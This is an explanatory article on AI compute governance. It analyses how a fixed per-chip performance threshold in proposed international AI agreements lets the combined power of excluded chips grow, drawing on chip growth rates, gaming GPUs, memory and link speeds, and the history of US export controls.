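# How computing power grows below a fixed AI chip threshold

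## Fixed chip thresholds and the chips they leave out

Under an AI compute agreement, states would limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence by controlling the computer chips it runs on. Such agreements have so far only been proposed. The proposals usually focus on chips above a set performance level, called the per-chip threshold. Owners of these covered chips would have to register them, open them to monitoring or keep them in an inspected building. Chips below the threshold, called excluded chips, would carry no such duties.

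A fixed threshold causes difficulty because manufacturers keep making the ordinary chips below it faster, until they nearly reach it, and people keep buying them. Each chip counts as harmless under the agreement, but their combined computing power grows and may eventually be enough for a training run that the agreement is meant to prevent. How soon that could happen depends on the hardware, the market for it, and how well weak chips work together.

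### Why agreements target chips

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations that gradually adjust the model's internal numbers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to monitor such training, Shavit (2023) notes that large runs occupy hundreds or thousands of specialized processors for weeks or months. These runs leave a physical and logistical footprint, and the organizations behind them are usually large companies or governments.

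*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives further reasons for targeting hardware. AI development requires it, governments can deny access to it, and few companies make it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated the supply chain is. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Inspectors who monitored those few sites could track new chips from the factory to the data center.

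Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage of making a model. Scher and Thiergart call the compute it uses a highly imperfect proxy for risk, because modifying or running an already trained model can also be dangerous. They focus on pre-training compute partly because policymakers already do.

### Units of work, speed and chip performance

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP/s, the number of those operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed, and confusing the two is the most common mistake in reading compute rules.

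The usual unit for comparing chip speeds is the H100, a data-center processor from the US company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Shavit rounds this to 10^15 operations per second (FLOP/s). At 16-bit precision, each number is stored in 16 binary digits. Using fewer digits makes the numbers less precise but lets a chip process them faster.

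US export controls score chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, so TPP counts it as two operations. The count leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. It performs about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the score is about the same. If number formats give different scores, the chip's TPP is the highest one.

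Performance density is TPP divided by the relevant area of silicon. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 has a density of 5 if that area is 800 square millimeters and 10 if it is 400. The measure identifies small chips that are weak in total but advanced for their size, several of which together would match a large one. Besides total performance and density, Scher and Thiergart list another US criterion, whether the seller markets the chip for data centers. The rules can therefore treat two processors of similar speed differently because one is marketed for gaming.

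These criteria have already changed once. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, revised a rule the agency had issued a year earlier. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 version. The agency disagreed, but it replaced the entry for advanced chips with simpler paragraphs and easier calculations.

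TPP also adds up across chips. The export regulations, as reproduced in August 2026 by the trade-information site CustomsMobile, require applicants for a license to export AI hardware to sum the TPP of every integrated circuit in each item. This applies only to exporters who are already seeking a license, so chips that need no license are never counted.

### Limits on a chip, a cluster and a training run

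The phrase "compute threshold" has three meanings in the policy literature, and a number that belongs to one is meaningless in another.

A chip limit, such as the US export-control threshold, applies to a single chip and is measured in TPP. A cluster limit applies to a group of chips that share a site or a network and is measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents. A run limit applies to all the computation used to train one model and is measured in FLOP, regardless of the hardware used or the time taken.

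Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds in four draft agreements and found outright bans on training runs starting at values from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Two of the four also ban processing speeds above 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined speed of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s.

A cluster's speed multiplied by its running time gives the total computation it performs, so limits on cluster size and on run size are related. Scher and colleagues use this relationship when they restrict unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, a cluster of that size would need two years to reach their run limit of 10^24 FLOP.

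Chip, cluster and run limits treat weak chips very differently. Suppose someone has 10,000 processors in one place, each a tenth as fast as an H100. A chip limit exempts all of them, and would exempt a million more. A cluster limit counts them as 1,000 H100-equivalents, so their owner must declare them. A run limit applies only once the total computation used for training exceeds the threshold, but an inspector with no record of the chips will struggle to notice when that happens.

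Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they focus on clusters and would monitor any set of chips that could train AI and is fast enough in total. But their draft would also track newly made chips from the factory onward, and that duty applies to "AI chips", a term whose precise definition they leave to an annex. The category "may" include hardware that was not designed for AI but works for it, which leaves undecided whether a fast gaming processor belongs there. This matters because a limit on clusters can only be enforced on clusters that someone finds, and sales and production records are among the main ways of finding them.

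### How many weak chips make up for a strong one

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 170 times the compute that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a model they place near the state of the art in August 2025. Suppose also that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, since processors in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Both numbers are assumptions. One H100 then delivers in a year:

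10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

Dividing the run by this figure gives about 40,000 H100-years, which is 40,000 H100s running for twelve months or 80,000 running for six. On chips a quarter as fast, which would have a TPP of about 4,000, the same run takes about 160,000 chip-years.

The answer depends a good deal on the assumed utilization. Scher and colleagues use 50%, which they call "realistic but optimistic" and which would reduce the run to about 32,000 H100-years. Shavit assumes full utilization to calculate how many chips inspectors must sample, a deliberately cautious choice for a verifier. At full utilization, the run needs only about 16,000 H100-years.

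The same division, at 40%, shows how much the size of the forbidden run matters.

| Training run | H100-years | Chip-years at a quarter of H100 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (lowest proposed ban) | 80 | 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 3,200 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (the assumed run) | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP (highest proposed ban) | 80,000 | 320,000 |

If an agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, chips at a quarter of H100 speed are a problem almost from the start, because a mid-sized company could buy the 320 needed for such a run. Exceeding a limit of 10^27 FLOP would take far more of them. A TPP threshold that is prudent in one agreement could therefore be useless in another that bans smaller runs.

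Counting four weak chips as equal to one strong one also overstates what the weak chips can do, because it assumes they work together as well as H100s do. They generally cannot, because they exchange data more slowly. Shavit gives a rate of 900 gigabytes per second between an H100 and other chips, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming processor. The right-hand column is therefore best read as a minimum.

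### What verification proposals do with excluded chips

People who design these agreements deliberately leave out weak chips, for good reasons. Shavit argues that enforcing rules on every small computation would mean surveilling citizens' use of their own computers, which he considers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Scher and colleagues want a threshold that no hobbyist crosses by accident with a few old gaming consoles; sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Inspection also has practical limits. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

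Shavit distinguishes data-center "ML chips" from consumer graphics processors (GPUs) and designs his system for the data-center chips. He would exempt data-center chips owned by individuals, as long as they remain a small fraction of the total, and would like to exempt some chips for education and small-scale research. He acknowledges that his system can't reliably detect training runs below a certain size, because developers could use chips already sold without the necessary security features or train less efficiently on non-specialized hardware.

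He expects the older chips to matter less over time as newer ones outpace them. That is right for a fixed stock of old hardware measured against an advancing frontier. But if the goal is to prevent a run of a fixed size in FLOP, it is wrong for excluded chips that are still in production, because the floor rises as long as new excluded chips add more speed than retirements remove.

Scher and Thiergart address the problem more directly. They adopt the US export-control criteria "for the sake of simplicity", note that the US had to revise those criteria because AI chips are hard to define, and leave a full analysis of which chips should count to later work. They also warn that verification would face major problems if people could pool gaming GPUs for a distributed training run, and that reducing this risk could threaten privacy. They cite cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for pooling on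 a large scale. They expect that whistleblowers or state intelligence would probably notice anyone gathering consumer hardware in bulk. That seems plausible for one huge purchase, but less so if the chips are already spread across many ordinary owners or the forbidden run needs only a few hundred of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary central processors (CPUs) from their analysis and leave to further research whether these could produce a violation. Their main finding depends on that choice. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden chips. They argue that only the last becomes intractable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. But new chips stay under control in their analysis because authorities track every AI accelerator from the factory,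 and this tracking does not cover the excluded chips. If the scope included consumer hardware, the control of new chips would look much weaker. In their plans for future work, they acknowledge that better hardware and training methods that need less communication will let a given amount of compute run on consumer GPUs.

Because they count only accelerators, Koopmanschap and Barten can also use ownership data that nobody has for the excluded chips. The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million trace to a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, so they estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for and that the largest possible hidden cluster is the same size. A similar bound for excluded chips has to come from estimates of how many the industry has made and how many still work.

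Putting a number on Shavit's floor takes three quantities: the speed of each excluded chip, the surviving stock of such chips, and the share of that stock that one training run can use. Multiplying the number of surviving chips by their average speed, as a fraction of an H100's, gives the stock in H100-equivalents. The largest run that this stock could support in a year is then

1.26 × 10^22 FLOP × surviving stock × usable share

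where the usable share allows both for the chips that no single actor could gather and for the efficiency lost in pooling the rest. With 16 million surviving chips at a quarter of H100 speed, to take purely illustrative numbers, the stock is 4 million H100-equivalents, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs 1% of it for a year. If the number of chips and their average speed both double, the run needs a quarter of 1%. A frozen threshold caps the speed of each excluded chip, at least as TPP measures it, but it does nothing to cap how many of them there are or how large a share one run can use.

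## How the best excluded chip improves under a fixed ceiling

A fixed threshold does not limit chip speed until manufacturers can build a chip faster than it allows. Until then, the best excluded chip is the best chip on the market.

### The ceiling model

Let B(t) be the TPP of the best chip on sale at time t, and let T be the frozen threshold. The TPP of the best excluded chip is then at most

E(t) = min(B(t), T)

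which means whichever of the two is smaller.

While B(t) is below T, the agreement covers no chips, and excluded chips improve at the industry's full rate. If the best chip doubles in speed every d years and negotiators set the threshold at k times the speed of today's best chip, the industry reaches it after d × log₂(k) years. A threshold at twice today's best speed is reached in one doubling time, and a threshold at ten times that speed in only about 3.3 doubling times.

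Once B(t) passes T, excluded chips can approach the threshold but not exceed it, so E(t) stops growing. B(t) keeps rising, so the ratio B(t)/T doubles every d years. This ratio is how many chips just below the threshold nominally equal one of the best covered chips. A chip just below the threshold falls further behind the frontier every year, although it contributes as much as before to a training run of a fixed size.

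Most chips on sale are slower than the best one, and they keep improving after E(t) levels off. A mid-range product that starts at a quarter of T can double in performance twice before it reaches T. The average excluded chip can therefore get faster for years after the best excluded chip has stopped. When a product line reaches T, its maker can either sell the next model as a covered chip or keep its performance just below T.

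The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes somebody always sells a chip just under the threshold. Real chips arrive in steps, so the best excluded chip may be well below the threshold for a while.

### How fast chips get faster

The doubling time d determines both how long the headroom lasts and how fast the gap grows afterwards. Two measurements of d differ. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits an exponential curve to 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and finds that 16-bit speed grew by 62.3% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit speed in machine-learning hardware grows by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years.

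If a threshold starts at ten times the speed of the best chip, the industry reaches it in 4.8 years at the higher growth rate and 7.5 years at the lower one. Ten years after that, the best chip is as fast as about 127 chips just under the threshold if speed grows at the higher rate, or about 22 at the lower one.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of chips. Epoch AI lists more than 180 accelerators from makers including Google, AMD, Huawei and several smaller Chinese firms, as well as some gaming cards that developers have used for machine learning. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such a broad sample gives too much weight to rarely used systems. They included only one product class from the dominant supplier so that the chips would be comparable.

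The treatment of tensor cores probably matters more. Nvidia introduced these circuits in 2017 to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is most of the work in training a model. Epoch AI tracks ordinary 16-bit speed and tensor speed as separate series, and describes the gain from tensor cores as additional to its 36%. Its table lists the H100 at 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the ordinary series and 9.9 × 10^14 in the tensor series, more than seven times as fast. Del Sozzo and colleagues use one series and switch to the tensor figure as soon as a chip has one. They argue that adding one kind of circuit leaves less space on the chip for the other.

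The series also start at different times. Epoch AI's 16-bit figures begin in 2016, and Nvidia's GPUs had no dedicated 16-bit hardware before then. Del Sozzo and colleagues start theirs in 2007, using 32-bit speeds for the older chips, so the arrival of 16-bit hardware also raises their growth rate.

Sparsity, the skipping of zeros, explains none of the gap, because the 62.3% growth rate is calculated without it. Nvidia's version doubles the theoretical speed when at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. Counting it would raise the growth rate to about 73% a year and shorten the doubling time to 1.27 years, but many computations don't have zeros in this pattern and so don't get the speedup.

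"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, claims much faster growth of a thousandfold in eight years (138% a year), partly because it mixes number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that it compares 16-bit operations on a 2016 chip with 4-bit operations on a 2024 chip, and includes sparsity for the newer chip. TPP would remove a factor of four for the shorter numbers and a factor of two for the sparsity, leaving growth of about 130-fold, or 84% a year. The eight years also include the introduction of tensor cores.

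For a threshold in TPP, the rate from the Nvidia study is the better guide to B(t) because the study, like TPP, counts tensor speed and ignores sparsity. Each year's best chip improved by 68.7% a year, doubling every 1.32 years, which is slightly faster than the whole sample. But Nvidia does not always make the best chip. In 2025, AMD's top data-center GPU was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's at 16-bit precision, and an agreement would have to cover both companies' chips. Epoch AI's broader sample is closer to the mix of products that would fall below a threshold, but its 36% rate leaves out the tensor cores that many of those products now have.

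Neither rate is a forecast. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because much of the gain came from steps that may soon yield less, such as shorter number formats and joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU. A slowdown would make the headroom last longer and the gap grow more slowly, but it would not lower the ceiling or make just-excluded chips any slower.

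### A threshold of 4,800 TPP

The United States used a TPP threshold of 4,800 in its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. Suppose an agreement had frozen T at that level and applied it to every chip, whatever its market.

Manufacturers already count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is the speed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. But they often advertise the speed with sparsity, which TPP excludes. Nvidia (2026), for example, lists the 8-bit speed of a server with eight B200 chips as "72 | 36" petaFLOPS, where the second number is the speed without sparsity. One petaFLOPS is 1,000 trillion operations per second, so each chip performs 4,500 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 36,000.

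Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both figures give a TPP of 4,992. The newest accelerator on sale, the Rubin GPU, performs 17,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits, according to Nvidia, and both give a TPP of 140,000. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion at 4 bits, but that figure includes sparsity and would inflate the TPP to 200,000.

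The last column below divides each chip's TPP by 4,800 to give the number of chips just below the threshold that nominally match it. The V100 figure is approximate because it comes from Epoch AI's rounded speed. Each GPU counts as one chip even if it contains several pieces of silicon, a convention Del Sozzo and colleagues also follow.

| Chip | Year | Speed without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Just-excluded chips that equal one |
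|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 120 | 16 | about 1,900 | 0.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 7.5 |
| B300 | 2025 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 11.3 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 | 29.2 |

In 2017 the threshold would have covered no Nvidia GPU. The A100 crossed it in May 2020 by only 4%, and a chip just below the threshold was then nearly as good as the best in the world. By October 2026, it took 29 chips just below the threshold to match one Rubin.

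We can also use this record to roughly check the growth rates over the 6.4 years or so from the A100 to October 2026. Starting from the A100's score, growth of 62.3% a year would give a ratio of about 23, and growth of 36% would give about 7. The actual ratio is 29. The faster rate comes much closer, partly because recent chips have gained more at short number formats than at 16 bits. In Nvidia's specifications, the B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16 bits, and its higher TPP comes entirely from 4-bit operations. At 16 bits alone, Rubin would score 64,000 and equal only 13 just-excluded chips. That implies growth of about 49% a year since the A100, which is between the two published rates.

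All of these speeds are theoretical peaks. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia calculates them at a boost clock speed, which a chip can hold only for a limited time. The ratios in the table compare these peaks and don't account for any loss from pooling.

Epoch AI's table also shows new chips filling the gap below a threshold. The fastest chip it lists before the A100 is the TPU v4i, an accelerator that Google built for its own data centers, with a TPP of about 2,200. When the A100 exceeded the 4,800 threshold, the best excluded chip on the list was therefore still at less than half of it. A year later Google introduced the TPU v4, which performs 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits and has a TPP of about 4,500, or 93% of the threshold. No rule at 4,800 existed then, so Google did not choose this speed to stay below one. With a rule in place, manufacturers would have a reason to fill such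 gaps deliberately. They would not need a new design, because they already sell the same silicon at several speeds by switching off some of its cores, partly to use chips with small defects.

### The ceiling in US export rules

US export controls are a real example of a ceiling, although it applies only to buyers in restricted countries. Del Sozzo and colleagues plotted the highest TPP on sale each year alongside the highest TPP that Nvidia could export under different versions of the rules. The lines for exportable chips flatten while the unrestricted line keeps rising, as the ceiling model predicts.

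Under the rules published in January 2025, the best exportable GPU was the H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export. The best unrestricted GPU in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the B300, had 23.6 times the H20's TPP. They give the B300 a TPP of 56,000, based on a slightly higher 4-bit speed than the one in Nvidia's specifications. That puts the H20's TPP at about 2,370, just under 2,400, one of the rules' limits.

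The gap depends heavily on the height of the ceiling. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved customers abroad buy the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and this cut the gap from 23.6 to 3.54. By coincidence, the gap under the original 2022 rules was also 3.54. Those rules covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 TPP and could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's H800 was as fast as an H100 but had slower connections, so the rules did not cover it.

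Rubin has about 59 times the TPP of an H20 and 9 times that of an H200. Both ratios are 2.5 times what they were before Rubin. If the ceiling stays where it is, every new generation will widen these gaps again.

The comparison is theoretical. Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that the controls work and that no company outside the controls' reach sells comparable chips. An international agreement would make the second assumption unnecessary only if every country that makes advanced chips joined.

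### Gaming cards reach the same ceiling

Gaming graphics cards are getting faster, as data-center chips are. They were not designed to train large models, but the circuits that render games can also do the arithmetic of machine learning, and Nvidia's gaming cards have also had tensor cores since 2018. The scores below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded speeds in Epoch AI's table, using 32-bit speeds for cards without tensor cores and 16-bit speeds for the rest.

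| Gaming card | Release | TPP | Share of a 4,800 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | November 2010 | 50 | 1% |
| GTX 980 | September 2014 | 160 | 3% |
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | 350 | 7% |
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 1,760 | 37% |
| RTX 3090 Ti | March 2022 | 2,560 | 53% |
| RTX 4090 | September 2022 | 5,280 | 110% |

The RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022, passed 4,800 about 28 months after the A100 did and was slightly faster by this measure. In 2020, only a few data-center accelerators could reach 4,800.

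Growth averaged 48% a year over the whole period, but much of that came from a fivefold jump between 2017 and 2018, when tensor cores were introduced. From the RTX 2080 Ti to the RTX 4090, it averaged 32% a year, a doubling every 2.5 years. The 48% figure may overstate future growth under a threshold set today, because the introduction of tensor cores was a one-time gain.

Epoch AI lists only the ordinary speeds of the RTX 4080 and RTX 4070, two cheaper cards from the same generation as the RTX 4090. If their tensor cores are four times as fast as their ordinary circuits, as in the RTX 4090, their scores are about 3,100 and 1,900. A threshold of 4,800 would then cover the RTX 4090 and exclude the other two. The RTX 4080, the best excluded card, would be at 65% of the ceiling, so its successors could be faster and still be excluded.

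When the cheaper cards reach the threshold depends on their growth rate, which neither study reports separately. A product line that starts at 1,900 will eventually reach 4,800 unless growth stops completely. This takes about three years if the line improves by 36% a year and nearly seven if it improves by 15%. The best card of a generation may improve faster than the rest. Between the 2020 and 2022 generations, performance rose by about 51% a year from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090, but by only 28% a year, estimated in the same way, from the RTX 3080 to the RTX 4080.

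A frozen threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary products. The 4,800 threshold originally covered specialized hardware that companies bought for data centers. A few years later it also covers chips in expensive home computers, and it may eventually cover chips in average ones. Inspectors who began with a limited number of large buyers would then have to register individual gamers, which is the surveillance of private computing that Shavit wanted to avoid.

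This puts pressure on whoever maintains the threshold, and both obvious responses weaken the ceiling. One is to raise T. If the parties raised it from 4,800 to just above the H100's score, the best excluded chip could be 3.3 times as fast as before, and matching one Rubin would take 9 just-excluded chips instead of 29. Every H100 already in use would also immediately become an excluded chip.

The other response is to exempt gaming cards regardless of their score, much as US rules consider whether the seller markets a chip for data centers. This spares gamers, but the formula for exempt cards then has no ceiling T. The best exempt card improves as fast as the gaming market allows, and the RTX 4090 was already 10% above the ceiling in 2022.

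## Improvements the threshold does not measure

An excluded chip can become more useful while its TPP stays the same. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800, so a rule written in TPP treats them the same. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 3.3 terabytes per second. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and reads it at 4.8 terabytes per second, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from the data-center contractor Introl. The H200 is up to 45% faster than the H100 on work that depends on memory.

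TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic rate. It leaves out memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the links between chips, and it only partly accounts for number formats. Chips below a fixed threshold can keep improving in all of these ways.

### Memory bandwidth

The circuits that do a GPU's arithmetic can store very little. They fetch the model's internal numbers, called parameters, from separate memory chips, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the two. If the numbers arrive too slowly, the circuits wait. In simplified form,

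usable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

where operations per byte means how much arithmetic the chip does with each byte it fetches. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes.

Inference, or running a trained model to get answers, involves little arithmetic per byte fetched from memory. To produce the next word for one user, the chip fetches each two-byte parameter once and uses it in one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. An H100 needs about 300 operations per byte to keep its circuits busy, so with a single user it reaches about a third of 1% of its peak. A company that serves many users at once does better, because the chip uses each fetched parameter for all of them. In pre-training, the chip processes thousands of words together and uses each parameter for all of them, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

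The table below applies the formula to three chips, in trillions of 16-bit operations per second. The H20, Nvidia's export chip, peaks at 148 trillion but has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

| Operations per byte | H100 (TPP 15,824) | H200 (TPP 15,824) | H20 (TPP 2,368) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 33 | 48 | 40 |
| 100 | 330 | 480 | 148 |
| 1,000 | 989 | 989 | 148 |

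TPP predicts the chips' relative speed only in the bottom row, which resembles pre-training. In the top row, the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100, though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that wanted the government to stop H20 exports, gives the same 20% advantage for inference. Above about 45 operations per byte, the H100 is faster.

The upper rows matter even to a regulator who cares only about training, because training now includes a good deal of inference. The Institute for Progress points out that developers use inference to generate synthetic training data and in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the successful ones. If half of a run's time on H100s goes to generating text at a speed limited by memory, the run would take 0.5 ÷ 1.2 + 0.5 × 6.7, or about 3.8 times as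 long, on the same number of H20s, compared with 6.7 times as long for a run of pure pre-training.

### Memory capacity

Memory capacity determines how large a model one chip can hold. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so inference needs at least three H100s or two H200s. Training needs far more memory, because the chips must also store the pending correction to each parameter, running averages of past corrections and often a more precise copy of the parameter. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so training the same model takes about 1.6 terabytes. That needs at least 20 H100s or 12 H200s, before counting the memory for intermediate results.

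Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) describes what happens when the data does not fit in a chip's memory. The chip can fetch it from the server's main memory, which is much slower, or developers can spread the model over more chips. They can also discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic. A chip with the same TPP but more memory avoids some of this extra work.

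Memory capacity matters especially for excluded chips, because a developer needs many of them to replace one covered chip. If each chip has more memory, the developer can split the model into fewer pieces, and the chips need to exchange less data.

### Links between chips

Training a large model can take thousands of chips, which must repeatedly share intermediate results and corrections to the parameters. Google used 6,144 chips to train its PaLM model. If the links between chips are slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle during each exchange. Inference depends much less on these links, because a model that fits on one chip needs none and a larger one often needs only the links inside a single server.

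PCI Express, the common standard for connecting a GPU to the rest of a computer, improved slowly. Epoch AI found that its bandwidth in machine-learning hardware rose from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, or about 12% a year. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, reached 900 gigabytes per second on the H100, seven times as much. A maker could add such a link to an excluded chip without changing its TPP. Epoch AI suggested monitoring link speed as an additional measure of hardware progress, because large-scale machine-learning experiments need fast communication between chips.

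### Number formats

Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so the score stays the same. Without the multiplication, a chip's score would double as soon as its maker added a format half as long, even for developers who can't use that format. A rule that counted only 16-bit operations would give a low score to a chip that was slow at 16 bits but very fast at 4. TPP would still give that chip a high score because it takes the highest result across formats.

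But multiplying by bit length also counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, even though the two are worth the same to a developer whose training works equally well at 8 bits. A chip at a ceiling of 4,800 TPP can perform 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits and 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. If developers learn to train with shorter numbers, each chip below the ceiling that supports them does more useful work with no increase in its TPP.

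The actual gain from shorter numbers varies by chip. Epoch AI found average speedups of about 8 times for 16-bit tensor cores, 13 times at 8 bits and 18 times at 4 bits, compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same GPU. Going from 16 bits to 8 therefore made the average chip about 1.6 times as fast, although the H100 doubles in speed. An 8-bit parameter also takes half as much memory and half as long to fetch as a 16-bit one.

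TPP can also overstate a chip's performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than the expected two. Its TPP is calculated from the 4-bit speed, so it is about 55% higher than the 8-bit speed would give. The extra 4-bit speed does not help a developer who trains at 8 bits.

In 2023 Epoch AI observed that training often still used longer numbers to preserve accuracy. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers. Shortening numbers can't keep producing gains for long, because going from 16 bits to 4 yields at most a factor of four and leaves few bits to remove.

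### How fast memory improves

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. The table shows yearly growth, with doubling times in parentheses. The first four rows come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the last comes from Epoch AI, which studied 47 accelerators from several makers.

| Chips | Memory size | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 23.4% (3.3 years) | 22.6% (3.4 years) |
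| Nvidia's best GPU each year | 29.8% (2.7 years) | 29.6% (2.7 years) |
| Nvidia data-center GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, from 2016 | 31.8% (2.5 years) | 26.8% (2.9 years) |
| All Nvidia data-center GPUs, per dollar | 9.0% (8 years) | 7.8% (9 years) |
| Accelerators from several makers, 2010–2023 | about 19% (4 years) | about 18% (4.1 years) |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has a very wide connection to the processor. Gaming cards use a cheaper kind of memory called GDDR. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that among Nvidia's data-center GPUs, memory size and bandwidth grew more slowly with GDDR than with HBM, by roughly 14 percentage points. With GDDR, size grew about 18% a year and bandwidth about 13%. Memory on gaming cards below a threshold would probably improve at closer to these rates.

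If an agreement froze TPP for ten years and memory bandwidth kept growing at 22.6% a year, new excluded chips would have 7.7 times the bandwidth by the end. That estimate is probably too high for chips that ordinary buyers can afford, because much of the past growth came from selling more expensive GPUs. At the measured rate, bandwidth per dollar would only double in ten years. Makers also added bandwidth partly to keep up with faster arithmetic. A frozen threshold would remove that reason, but demand for inference would still give them a reason to add more.

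The arithmetic speed of covered chips has grown much faster than their memory bandwidth. In Nvidia's data-center GPUs, 16-bit speed per unit of memory bandwidth grew by 32.5% a year. The gap between covered and excluded chips is therefore much smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 but only twice its memory bandwidth.

### October 2022: a test of speed and links

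US export controls show in detail how chipmakers respond when a rule measures some attributes of a chip and leaves out others. The first rule on AI chips, in October 2022, required a license to export a chip to China only if it reached 4,800 TPP and its links carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The link test counted data going to or from chips "other than volatile memories", according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), an overview by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Volatile memory is a chip's working memory, so the rule measured how fast a chip exchanged data with other processors but not how fast it read its own memory.

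The license requirement applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a chipmaker could avoid it by falling short of either one. Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same TPP but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600 and 900. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips as otherwise basically identical, except that the H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI training hardly uses.

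The 2022 rule also created a second, much lower category. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, a chip fell into this category if it had either a speed of 8 trillion operations per second or links of 150 gigabytes per second. The category carried few restrictions of its own, but it became important in 2025.

### October 2023: performance density and the H20

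A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link test. As Export Compliance Daily reported, the agency wanted to reach chips that were below the 2022 limits but still useful for training. By then, according to the Institute for Progress, the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months. The new rule used TPP and performance density, and for data-center chips it came to this:

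| TPP | Density at which the rule covers the chip |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| below 1,600 | none |

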